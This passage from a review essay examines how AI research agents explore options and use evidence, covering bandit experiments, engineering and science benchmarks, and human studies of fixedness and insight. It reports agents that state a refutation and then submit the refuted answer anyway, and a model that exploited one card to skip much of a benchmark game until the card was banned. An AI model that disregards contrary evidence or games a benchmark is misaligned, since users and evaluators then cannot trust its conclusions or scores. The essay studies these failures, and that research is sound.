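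UCB returns to an arm because it has little data on that arm, whereas a high temperature makes the model switch at random, whether or not there is anything to learn. Wang and colleagues conclude that temperature mostly changes how the behaviour looks and leaves the underlying strategy unchanged. However, they limited each answer to one token, so the models, unlike a typical research agent, had no room to reason.

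### Knowing the rule without following it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at why models explore badly. It tested Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters over 50 rounds. With ten arms, the two larger models tried only 65% on average. With 20 arms, the largest models tried 45%. The models tried few new arms after the first ten rounds and mostly picked the best of those they had already tried. This is worse than the greedy rule in the example, which tries every arm once.

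The smallest model had a different problem. When its history repeated one action many times, it chose that action 96% of the time, even if the reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this frequency bias and suspect it comes from training on text, which teaches a model to continue patterns.

Schmied and colleagues then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each arm's score and act on the result. It identified the highest-scoring arm in 87% of cases. In those cases it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time (64% in the paper's introduction) it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. They call this the knowing-doing gap. The research agents that ignored their own exploration schedules did something similar on a larger scale.

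Choi and colleagues got a somewhat different result in a follow-up to the delegation experiment, in which Qwen2.5-7B chose between peers with success rates of 0.6 and 0.4. With the ordinary prompt, the model mostly chose the worse peer in the last ten rounds in 50% of runs, no better than if it had picked a peer by coin toss at the start and stayed with it. Putting the upper confidence bound (UCB) formula in the prompt cut that share to 23%. When a calculator computed the scores and the model only had to choose, the share fell to zero.

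The Qwen model followed the scores when it had them but struggled to calculate them, while the Gemma model often ignored scores it could calculate. Both models are small by current standards and the prompts differed, so we can't conclude much from this contrast. In both studies, however, models chose well once the exploring or counting was done for them. When Schmied and colleagues made the agent try every arm once at the start, the largest Gemma model nearly matched UCB, so it could use evidence about the arms that it didn't gather on its own.

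### Training can lower regret and still cause lock-in

Developers could also train models to explore. Schmied and colleagues trained models on bandit games with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The smallest Gemma model then tried 12 percentage points more of the arms. Adding a bonus for each untried arm during training raised the share of arms tried from 50% to 70%. Much depends on what the training rewards. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B to complete tasks reduced the share of checkpoints it found in free exploration from 28.5% to 18.8%.

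In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show why average regret can be a misleading measure of success. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on games of 50 rounds and tested them on games of 300. Some versions learned from rewards and others learned to imitate UCB. Training worked by the usual measures. The larger model chose the best arm 63% of the time before training. The best trained version, which earned reward for matching UCB's choices, did so 86% of the time and beat UCB.

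But suffix failures became more common. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm for the second half of a game, while the best trained version did so in 9.4% of games. The untrained model kept trying every arm, which was wasteful but protected it from lock-in. The trained models usually found the best arm sooner, but occasionally stopped choosing it for the rest of the game.

The failure rates rest on only 64 games, so 9.4% is six games, and UCB had three failures of its own. The comparison would be weak if Chen and colleagues hadn't also found a mechanism. In 98% of its written reasoning, the model that imitated UCB used a slightly different formula:

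Q(a) + c√(ln(N(a) + 1) / N(a)).

The formula no longer includes the total number of rounds t, only the arm's own count, so the bonus for a neglected arm stays the same however long the agent ignores it. In the example where the arms give a reward with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and with the value c = 0.5 that Chen and colleagues used for UCB, the better arm's score would stay at 0.42 after one failure. The worse arm's score would nearly always stay above that, because it gives a reward about half the time.

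The model probably learned this version because UCB, after exploring at the start, picks the arm with the highest average in most rounds. A student rewarded for matching UCB's choices can therefore get most of the reward by being greedy. The few rounds in which UCB goes back to check a neglected arm prevent lock-in, but they count for little in training.

### Arms with names, and newer models

The arms in most of these experiments are buttons or colours, so the model has no reason to prefer one before it starts. Research options have names that a model has usually read about. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tests the effect of names that point towards the best arm or away from it. With three arms in the abstract version of the game, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.00 by turn 9 when the names were helpful and 0.79 when they were misleading, on a scale where 0 is perfect. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite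 tried nearly every arm, and its regret rose only from 0.13 with helpful names to 0.27 with misleading ones. With five arms and misleading names, Qwen tried an average of 1.1 arms and had a regret of 0.97.

When the names were helpful, Qwen did better than the model that explored. Someone who knows a field well can reasonably skip methods that look hopeless. But an agent that skips an option gets no evidence about whether it was right to, so it can't tell from its results whether its knowledge is good or just familiar.

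Most of the models in these studies are now old. The most recent results from a bandit-like task are in *Explore or Confirm?* (October 2026), which tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to choose which candidates to measure, using noisy measurements, and then pick one. Three of the five spent too many measurements re-testing candidates they had already measured. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead relied too heavily on single measurements.

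In the study, all three models lost more points to poor exploration than to choosing badly at the end. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.93 to exploration and 0.16 to its final choice, Opus 4.7 lost 1.02 and 0.12, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.70 and 0.38. Gemini's smaller exploration loss partly offset its larger loss at the final choice, and the three models' final picks were about equally good. Newer models therefore still explore poorly, but not always through the greedy lock-in seen in GPT-4.

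This test ran Opus 4.7 with reasoning switched off, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro at their lowest reasoning setting. None of the bandit studies here covers the strongest late-2026 models at full reasoning, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A model that can write and run code could also implement UCB in a few lines, but it would still have to recognise that its situation calls for it, which is much easier in a game with numbered buttons than in the middle of a research project.

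### From arms to engineering tasks

In engineering, an agent can usually improve its current solution in small steps, so settling too early often means refining a mediocre design. In a simple version of this problem from *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model searches for the highest point of a hidden landscape by querying its height at chosen points. Qwen2.5-7B often found a local peak early and used most of its remaining budget on nearby points. Across all the tasks and budgets in the study, simple programs that explored first and exploited later outperformed the language models.

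*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 36 realistic tasks, such as speeding up a program or training a small model. Each task starts with code that works but is deliberately slow or weak. The agent has 2 to 12 hours to improve it and can measure its progress any number of times. A hidden test then scores the final result from 0 to 1. On the speed tasks, matching a human-written reference solution earns 0.5.

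Claude Opus 4.6 came first with an average score of 0.68, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.50. GPT-5.4 scored 0.36, below several open-weight models. Xu and colleagues found that an agent's persistence in measuring, editing and measuring again predicted its final score better than the quality of its first attempt did.

One task was to speed up attention, a core calculation in language models, on a single processor thread. The starting code took about 750 milliseconds and the reference solution 100. Opus 4.6 reduced the time to 18 milliseconds in about 40 minutes, over 44 rounds of changes and measurements. Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models reached between 50 and 80 milliseconds and then stopped improving. Grok 4.20 ran the test script only once before it finished. Qwen 3.6 Plus prematurely rejected a better solution than the one it submitted because it misread a rule and wrongly concluded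 that the solution broke it.

Xu and colleagues read all 302 of the main runs that scored zero, about a quarter of the total. Some models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, often submitted after very little exploration. Others, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, often ran out of time before submitting anything, sometimes after spending hours on reasoning and only a few minutes on experiments. Telling every agent to keep going would help the first group but hurt the second.

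Persistence correlates with success, but this could partly be because an agent that keeps finding improvements has more reason to continue. A comparison of scaffolds gives better evidence. Xu and colleagues moved four models to a scaffold whose prompt told them not to submit at the first pass and to keep optimising. Two of the weaker models scored 0.13 and 0.20 higher there than in the default scaffold, and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.64, compared with 0.21 in a more lightweight scaffold.

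GPT-5.4, however, scored 0.03 lower than in the default scaffold, and it was the best of the four models in the lightweight scaffold. This is evidence against the claim that it ranked low mainly because it stopped too soon, since an instruction to continue should then have helped. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons well in one pass has less to gain from trial and error. That may be true, but it would make persistence a less general explanation than their main result suggests.

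The persistence that AutoLab rewards is also mostly local revision. The criterion for success is defined and the agent can check its progress within minutes, so another round of changes is usually worth trying. The TabPFN agent also revised its paper repeatedly, but the revisions couldn't fix a main argument that didn't hold up.

### When the best option is not on the list

In a bandit problem, the agent is given the full list of arms, though it may not know which is best. The guarantees for UCB and Thompson sampling only compare the agent's performance with that of the best arm on the list, so they don't cover reframing, which adds a new arm.

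In the hospital example, suppose the agent treats five internal signals as five arms, and each detects a real drop in accuracy 20% of the time. UCB would divide the tests sensibly among them and have zero regret, because no signal on the list is better than the others. If having a nurse check fifty patients a week would detect 90% of the drops, the agent's detection rate is 70 percentage points lower than it could be, but its regret excludes this gap because the nurse check isn't on the list. Once someone adds it, μ* rises from 0.2 to 0.9, and the recalculated regret for each earlier round is 0.7.

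Mathematicians have extended the theory to bandits with an unlimited supply of arms, but these models assume that new arms come from a fixed source. A research agent has to get new options from the same model that produced its first list, and even agents working in parallel tend to converge on similar ideas.

AutoLab falls in between. Its tasks fix the goal and the score but leave the agent to come up with its own methods. One task asks for a faster way to count the edits that separate two words. An agent can spend hours optimizing the usual method, which fills in a table cell by cell, but the large gain comes from a different algorithm that packs a whole row of the table into one machine word. An agent that thinks of this algorithm has added an option to its list. However, the algorithm is already known and the agent can tell within minutes whether it works, while a new framing for an open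 research question is not already known and takes longer to test.

*Explore or Confirm?* also found that models re-tested less when they could see a list of the candidates they hadn't tried. Such a list would be easy to add to a research scaffold and might have helped the personas agent, but it can't include a framing that nobody has thought of yet.

Bandit rules could also help agents that reject an option too early. UCB never drops an arm for good, so an agent that followed it would eventually retry a sound method that had failed once because of a bug. But the TabPFN agent's six signals probably don't work, and under UCB it would have kept cycling through them until the budget ran out.

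## Evidence that is ignored or misread

The bandit algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling assume that the agent reads each reward correctly, which is easy when the reward is either 0 or 1. A research agent gets results with several possible explanations, so it has to judge how much each result should change its beliefs. It can err by ignoring a strong result or by dropping an idea because of a weak one.

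### How far a result should move a belief

Suppose an agent gives its hypothesis a 30% chance of being true and runs a test that comes out either positive or null. The test's power is the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is true. Its false-positive rate, here 5%, is the chance of a positive result if the hypothesis is false. After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | null) = 0.30 × (1 − power) / [0.30 × (1 − power) + 0.70 × 0.95].

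If a test has a power of 0.90, a null result lowers the probability that the effect is real from 0.30 to 0.04, and the agent can reasonably move on. A test with a power of 0.30 would miss a real effect 70% of the time, so a null result from it lowers the probability only to 0.24.

An agent that drops the hypothesis at 0.24 has rejected it prematurely, because it has treated the weak test as if it were the strong one. Kirgis and colleagues describe the rejections in both of their expert-graded projects this way. Lowering the probability to about 0.05 would take seven independent null results from the weak test.

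A positive result from the weak test, however, would raise the probability to 0.72. Small, quick experiments are therefore a sensible way to find promising ideas, but a negative result from one is weak grounds for rejecting an idea.

An agent that ignores a null result keeps its probability at 0.30. That is nearly right after the weak test but about seven times too high after the strong one. The strength of the ignored results therefore matters more than their number. Researchers seldom know a test's power in advance, but they can estimate it by planting an effect of the expected size in the data and counting how often the test detects it.

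### What agents did with their results in eight scientific domains

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how agents use evidence, with more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. Some tasks were workflows with a known path to the answer, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope. Others required the agent to infer something hidden, such as the ions in a solution, the structure of a molecule or the wiring of a circuit. Planning the synthesis of a molecule fell in between.

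The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They did well on many workflows when the task gave them enough guidance, but much worse when they had to infer something. In one scaffold, Sonnet 4.5 identified the unknown ions in 60% of runs at the easiest level and 28% at the hardest.

To see how the agents reasoned, Ríos-García and colleagues had a model label the steps in a sample of traces as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgment, update or commitment. The model then linked related steps, for example a result to the hypothesis it contradicted. A program searched the resulting graphs for patterns such as an unused result, which is evidence with no link to any later judgment or hypothesis. The table gives the share of traces that contained each pattern.

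| Pattern | All models | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Beliefs never updated | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Claim never tested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Revision after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several tests converging on one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The text of the paper's appendix conflicts with this table, giving revision rates after a refutation of only 4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o. The figures in the text are probably a mistake, because the table fits the overall rates much better.

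The 68% is easy to misread because it includes every trace in which the agent left even one result unused. An agent with a 10% chance of overlooking each result would overlook at least one in 69% of runs with eleven results. The labels also count every tool output as evidence, including routine ones that need no interpretation. That may be why the rate was higher in workflows (82%) than in tasks that called for hypotheses (60%). Sonnet 4.5 tended to make more tool calls and so had more outputs to overlook, which may be why it looks worst on this measure although it was the most successful of the three models.

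The 71% includes runs in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no updating. The 26% is a share of all traces, not of hypotheses that faced contrary evidence. N. M. Anoop Krishnan, one of the paper's authors, says in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* that AI "refuses to change the hypothesis or the plan" even when the evidence is clear. His claim is too strong for Sonnet 4.5, which revised a hypothesis after a refutation in 41% of traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%.

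Individual traces are better evidence of a problem. In one, Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown compound was an isopropyl ester and simulated the ester's spectrum. The simulation showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed one from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then attributed the mismatch to simulation errors and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. In another run, the same model asked for a list of molecules with the right formula. The list of 20 candidates included the correct one, but the agent ignored the list and kept guessing structures one at a time.

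### How reliable the labels are

Sonnet 4.5, one of the three models under test, also did the labelling. Its instructions probably made the agents look worse than they were, because it had to leave out any link it was unsure of and use only what the agent had written down. It also read each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a conclusion much later in the run. The first pattern in the table is defined by a missing link, so all of these choices push its rate up.

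In one example from Ríos-García and colleagues, GPT-4o was setting up a molecular simulation and mistook a folder for the file it needed. They present the run as a case of fixed belief because the agent proposed six hypotheses and never revised any of them. But by the last error in the excerpt, its script pointed to a file inside the folder. The agent seems to have corrected the mistake without writing that it had been wrong, and the labels can't capture that kind of change.

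Three experts checked the model's labels on 25 traces. They agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time, but they accepted nearly every label, so they would have agreed almost as often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. The kappa between the experts was 0.067, so they seldom marked the same labels as wrong. Checking existing labels is also a poor way to find missing ones.

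The models are also old. This version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024, and the other two models date from 2025. Science News notes that the benchmark had yet to test agents built on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-OSS-120B does in fact reason this way, but 41% of its traces contained malformed replies, so it was hardly a fair test. The traces show that agents sometimes state a refutation and then disregard it, but they are a poor guide to how often a current agent would do so. This is particularly true for a research project of several days, because these agents had only 20 to 40 model calls per task.

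### Whether the fault lies in the model or the scaffold

Ríos-García and colleagues also asked how much of the agents' success depended on the model and how much on the scaffold. They used separate quizzes to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain, then fitted a statistical model that predicted task success from these abilities, the task, the scaffold and how detailed the tool descriptions were. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the task's domain and difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They conclude that better scaffolds alone won't repair the agents' reasoning and that developers will have to train models to reason differently.

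The 1.5% can't support that conclusion. A factor's share of the variance depends on how much the experiment varied that factor, and this experiment ran three very different models in just two simple scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the agent wrote its reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and the other used structured tool calls. Neither had a separate planner, an organized memory or a protocol that forces the agent to update its beliefs. The 1.5% is also a share of the variance in task success, so it doesn't directly measure what makes an agent revise a hypothesis.

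Even the choice between these two scaffolds sometimes made a large difference. GPT-OSS-120B built a correct surface for a catalyst simulation in every run with structured tool calls and in none with ReAct, probably because of its malformed replies. The statistical model gives a scaffold the same effect for every language model, so it can't represent a difference like this. Kimi K2.6's score on the AutoLab engineering tasks also depended heavily on the scaffold.

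Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help. They took tasks that agents sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and replayed part of an earlier run to a new agent as if it were the agent's own work. They replayed either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The scaffold ran the tools again, so the agent saw real outputs.

On machine-learning pipeline tasks, giving the agent the first one or two steps of a successful run was enough to raise its success rate. On tasks that involved identifying molecules and ions or planning syntheses, success rose only when the agent was given nearly the whole run, which contained most of the answer. This is some evidence that the difficulty of these chemistry tasks is spread over the whole run.

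The replays of failed runs bear more directly on framing. An agent that inherited nearly all of a failed attempt to identify a molecule or an ion succeeded at most 12% of the time, while success in the machine-learning task stayed at 40% or above. Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the drop as anchoring, meaning that the agent stuck to the faulty reasoning in its context. That is plausible, but in the ion task the agent had a limited amount of the sample, and the replayed experiments may have used up what it needed to start again. Molecule identification had no such limit, so the drop there is better evidence of anchoring.

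### Right results with wrong explanations

An agent can also get a valid result and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, studied this in 28 runs on a particle-physics problem. The agents could simulate muons and electrons passing a light detector buried in ice, and had to find out whether photon arrival times at the detector distinguish the two.

The share of an event's photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first distinguishes muons from electrons. At 10 metres, this share averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, because one short stretch of a muon's straight track sends its light directly at the detector. The spread of arrival times is wider for muons at 20 and 25 metres, but it is about the same for both particles at 10 metres, so it can't distinguish them at that distance.

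Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did eight. In four of the Opus runs and three of the Gemini runs, Eulig found that the result was reproducible but the agent's explanation conflicted with its own data or went beyond it. The conference listing for *Position* gives four Gemini cases, probably because the full paper puts one run, whose result also failed, in a separate category.

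Three of the Opus cases came from the five runs with an open-ended prompt. The agents correctly guessed that early light matters, but they measured it as the share of photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own duration. At 10 metres this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, which the agents misread as a sharper initial burst from electrons. Electron events contain about eight times as many photons at this distance, and a few late photons stretch the event's duration, so most of the light falls into the first quarter.

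The agents misread the gap between 0.92 and 0.69. We would expect that gap if electrons produce a sharper burst, but stragglers would produce it too. By Bayes' rule, a result that is about equally likely under both explanations shouldn't change which one an agent favors. A fixed window of one nanosecond would have distinguished the two explanations, because muons come out ahead in it, but none of the three agents tried it.

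Describing these agents as defending claims that their data contradict is a little harsh, because the contradiction was in the raw data and nobody had calculated it yet. One agent wrote that electrons have "a higher early fraction than muons", which is true of the quantity it had measured. Eulig classified all the runs alone and after the fact, and another physicist might have accepted that statement.

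In the remaining Opus case, which is clearer, five agents received background notes falsely claiming that electrons have the larger share of early photons. All five calculated the share, found it was larger for muons and rejected the claim. One then chose the spread of arrival times as its best measure and said that a muon's geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table listed spreads of 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons at 10 metres. It also dismissed the early share as unreliable, although muons had the larger share at all three distances in the same table.

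This agent corrected an error in its instructions but not a later one of its own. The prompt had asked it to calculate the quantity that refuted the false claim, whereas nothing prompted it to test its own explanation. Agents may therefore be better at revising a belief when someone has already given them a way to test it. That fits the five runs in which Eulig supplied the formula for the early share. All the agents reproduced it and noticed that it became unreliable at 25 metres, where only about four photons arrive per event.

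Another five Opus agents had to follow a fixed procedure that included a section on what could be wrong. None of them defended a false explanation, but four rejected the good measure prematurely because of a single setting, the window length. They tried windows of 5 to 200 nanoseconds and found only a weak difference between the particles. The difference is clearest between 0.5 and 2 nanoseconds, so their test had little power to find it. Three of the four then counted photons instead, which does separate the particles but doesn't answer the question about arrival times.

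With the same procedure, the Gemini models still gave a false explanation in both runs. They had only one run per prompt and used a different scaffold, so the contrast may be due to chance. Eulig claims only that such failures exist, and 28 runs in one simulation can't show that they are common.

One of the Gemini cases also shows that contrary evidence can be hard to judge. The agent found a wider spread for muons at 10 and 20 metres but a narrower one at 25. It attributed the narrower spread to scattering and still called the spread "a robust indicator". When the data from all runs are combined, the spread at 25 metres is also wider for muons, so the contrary result was noise. The agent was right to keep its measure despite one weak result, but it had no evidence that scattering caused that result.

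Eulig proposes testing the agent's explanation by using it to predict the result in a setting that the agent didn't use as support, then comparing the prediction with the data. This caught four of the seven cases, and recalculating the early share with a fixed window caught the other three. Both checks were designed after the cases were known, so catching all seven doesn't show how well they would work on new ones.

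### Learning from repeated play

Stronger models have since replaced all of those in the two studies, and there is some evidence from a board game that newer models learn more from their results. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which an agent repeatedly plays the opening of an obscure card game, Earthborne Rangers, and takes notes. The agent can achieve up to 21 objectives per playthrough. Only the last few playthroughs count, so it can use the earlier ones to learn.

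In July 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement over 30 playthroughs of a card game. They kept losing cards to "fatigue", the game's version of damage, and the day ends when the player's deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1, and random play loses 3.5. The losses in every game were evidence that the models were playing carelessly, but they didn't change how they played.

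They also tried few of the 32 basic deck types, even though Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. Written advice from an experienced player gained them only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was only part of the problem. An outside audit that month, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, found that agents didn't correct contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes.

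Epoch AI separates learning from initial skill by comparing two versions of the test. In one, the agent plays eight practice games before two scored ones. In the other, it plays only the two scored games. The learning score is the best result with practice minus the best result without it. At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without, and other frontier models achieved two or three more.

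A gain of five objectives out of 21 is substantial, though it comes from a single experimental setting, and the later experiments used only five runs each. Epoch AI also reports that more capable models take better notes. It had turned down the auditors' suggestion to make agents reorganize their notes regularly, because it wanted to measure whether they would do so unprompted. At least in this game, agents now learn from experience.

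The benchmark mostly measures local revision. The agent gets the rulebook and knows that it has to complete as many objectives as possible, but it must discover what they are. A bad strategy produces a low score within one playthrough, and the agent can start again with a different deck. The TabPFN agent had no such score from which to learn that its whole approach was poor. It had only reviews, which it could answer by narrowing its claims. Better learning in the game should help an agent choose between approaches when the results are easy to compare, but it's less clear that it would help an agent recognize that it is working on the wrong question.

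One episode comes closer to reframing. According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a staff page that summarizes the October results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by using a single card that let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and travel. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then banned the card so that the benchmark would test a wider range of skills. Earlier models had also played the card, but none had worked out how much it could do.

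## How people get stuck on a problem and get unstuck

The best human player of Earthborne Rangers found the same trick as GPT-6 Astra, so people can see new uses for familiar things. But they often don't, and psychologists have studied why since the 1930s. Their experiments mostly use short puzzles with known answers, and researchers have since given several of these puzzles to language models. The puzzles are much simpler than a research project, but an experimenter can change one detail and count how many more people get stuck.

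### Objects with a usual purpose

The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people tacks, matches, small boxes and other objects, and asked them to fix small candles to a door. The solution is to tack the boxes to the door and stand the candles on them. *On Problem-Solving* (1945), the English translation of Duncker's 1935 book, reports that all seven people who got empty boxes solved the problem, but only three of the seven whose boxes held the candles, tacks and matches did. Duncker called this functional fixedness, meaning that a person fails to see an unusual use for an object because its usual use comes to mind.

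With only seven people per group, all four failures would land in the full-box group about 3.5% of the time even if the boxes' contents made no difference. Adamson (1952), in *Functional Fixedness as Related to Problem Solving*, repeated the experiment with 57 people and got a similar result. About 40% succeeded with full boxes and 86% with empty ones.

The effect is real, but the success rate depends heavily on how the problem is presented. Frank and Ramscar (2003) gave Stanford undergraduates a written version with the original instructions, and 23% solved it. With phrases such as "box of matches" underlined, 55% did. Underlining every noun except "box" had a similar effect, so the underlining didn't work just by drawing attention to the box.

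Using an object for one purpose can cause fixedness even a few minutes later. In an experiment by Birch and Rabinowitz (1951), participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The solution is to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. The only heavy objects were an electrical switch and a relay. People who had just wired the relay into a circuit all used the switch as the weight, and most of those who had wired the switch used the relay. Engineering students who had wired neither used the two equally often. Afterwards, participants said the object they had chosen was obviously the better one. Since the two groups gave this explanation for opposite choices, it can't have been the real cause.

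Fixedness seems to come with learning what things are for. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, found that six- and seven-year-olds were slower to use a box as a support if it had first been used as a container, while five-year-olds were not slower. Fixedness also develops in people who grow up with few specialised tools. German and Barrett (2005), in *Functional Fixedness in a Technologically Sparse Culture*, found it among adolescents of the Shuar, a people of the Ecuadorian Amazon.

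### A method that keeps working

People can get stuck on methods as well as objects. In 1942, the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people measured out a set amount of water with three unmarked jars, A, B and C. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solver fills B, then uses it to fill A once, leaving 106, and C twice, leaving 100. The rule is B − A − 2C. The table shows this problem and three later ones from the set that DePaul University's *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)* reproduces.

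| A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Shorter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
| 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |

Luchins's participants first solved five problems that needed the long rule. They then got "critical" problems like the second and third in the table, where both the long rule and a shorter method work, and finally an "extinction" problem like the last one, where the long rule fails. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that over 80% missed the shorter method on the critical problems and 64% failed the extinction problem. In a control group that had skipped the five practice problems, only 5% failed it. Psychologists use the terms "mental set" and "Einstellung effect" for repeating a method that worked before when a simpler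 or better one is available.

A more recent experiment supports only part of this. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 undergraduates between 0 and 40 practice problems. With no practice, 76% used the short method on both of the first critical problems, compared with 27% after five practice problems and 7% after 40. But after five practice problems, the number Luchins used, every student solved the extinction problem. The failure rate rose only with much more practice, and after 40 problems just 43% solved it.

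The groups averaged fewer than 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough. The students also worked at their own pace, which may have made it easier to recover. The results suggest that very little practice makes people overlook a shortcut, but it takes much more to leave them stuck once the old method fails. Luchins had reported that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, which Crooks and McNeil's results contradict.

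Overlooking a shortcut may not be a mistake, because the long rule still gives the right answer on a critical problem and looking for something better takes time. *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) reanalysed Luchins's data with a model of a person who starts with a preference for methods that have worked and has limited time to improve on it. The model reproduced the effects of all the conditions Luchins had tried, including time pressure and warnings. This makes the habit reasonable on average, but it can still lead to wrong answers, as when someone concludes that 25 units can't be measured with jars of 28 and 3.

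### Chess players who thought they were looking elsewhere

People in the jar experiments had only a few minutes of practice, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested experts, in this case strong chess players. They showed the players a position with a well-known five-move checkmate, the "smothered mate", and a less familiar checkmate in three moves, and asked for the shortest solution. Half of the International Masters found the three-move solution, as did 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the weakest of the three groups. The researchers then moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of the players found the shorter solution.

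Chess ratings provide a measure of this effect. International Masters are about five standard deviations above the average player. In the original position, they did about as well as players three standard deviations weaker did in the altered one, where 63% of those weaker players succeeded. A player almost never loses to someone that much weaker. But the stronger experts were less vulnerable, so the results don't support the popular idea that expertise makes people more rigid.

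The evidence for that idea is mixed elsewhere too. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which waitresses and bartenders judged the surface of water in a tilted glass less accurately than other people, but a better-controlled replication found that people with more experience of handling liquids did better.

To find out why players missed the shorter solution, the team recorded the eye movements of other Candidate Masters. All of those who saw the original position said they had looked for a shorter checkmate after finding the smothered one. But *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* reports that their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet conclude that the first idea steers attention towards information that fits it, without the person noticing.

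Eye movements are an imperfect measure of thought, since a player can look at one square and think about another. But the players' own reports were clearly a poor guide to how widely they had searched. The old idea also continued to slow players down. Those who had already seen the original position took 78 seconds to solve the altered one, compared with 37 seconds for similar players who had not.

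Expert chess players could abandon a first idea once they saw that it failed, but had more trouble abandoning one that was good enough. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices on positions with a familiar-looking move. In one position, that move was good but not the best, and eight people in each group chose it. In three others, it was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and they gradually looked at it less. The personas agent was in a similar situation to the players with the good move when it stopped exploring after some basic positive results.

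Learning a better solution can also produce a new fixation. In a chess experiment by Saariluoma (1990), 10 of 12 players missed both shorter solutions to a problem. Half of them then practised one of these solutions and half the other. When they saw the problem again, each group found the solution it had practised and missed the other.

### Two theories of insight

Some problems can't be solved within the solver's first way of seeing them. Solving one usually means restructuring its elements or dropping an assumption the solver had imposed on it, as *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making* explains in its account of Duncker's work. Psychologists call this insight, and it is the closest thing in their experiments to reframing. They have two competing theories of it.

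According to Stellan Ohlsson's 1992 representational change theory, people reading a problem recall knowledge from similar problems, including assumptions about which moves are allowed. If those assumptions rule out the solution, they reach an impasse, where they have tried every move their current framing suggests. They can escape by dropping one of the assumptions (relaxing a constraint) or by seeing a familiar whole as separate parts (breaking up a chunk).

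Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, tested both with false equations in Roman numerals made of matchsticks. The solver has to make each equation true by moving one stick. Consider these two:

IV = III + III

XI = III + III

The matchstick problems IV = III + III and XI = III + III both have the solution VI = III + III. In the first, the solver moves the single stick from the left of the V to its right. In the second, the solver slides one of the crossed sticks of the X to make a V. People found the second much harder. The theory predicts this, because IV splits into two meaningful symbols but X splits into two slanted sticks that mean nothing on their own.

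To solve another equation, III = III + III, the solver turns the plus sign into an equals sign, giving III = III = III. This requires giving up two assumptions from school arithmetic: that people change only the numbers, not the operators, and that an equation has only one equals sign. This type of problem was also very hard.

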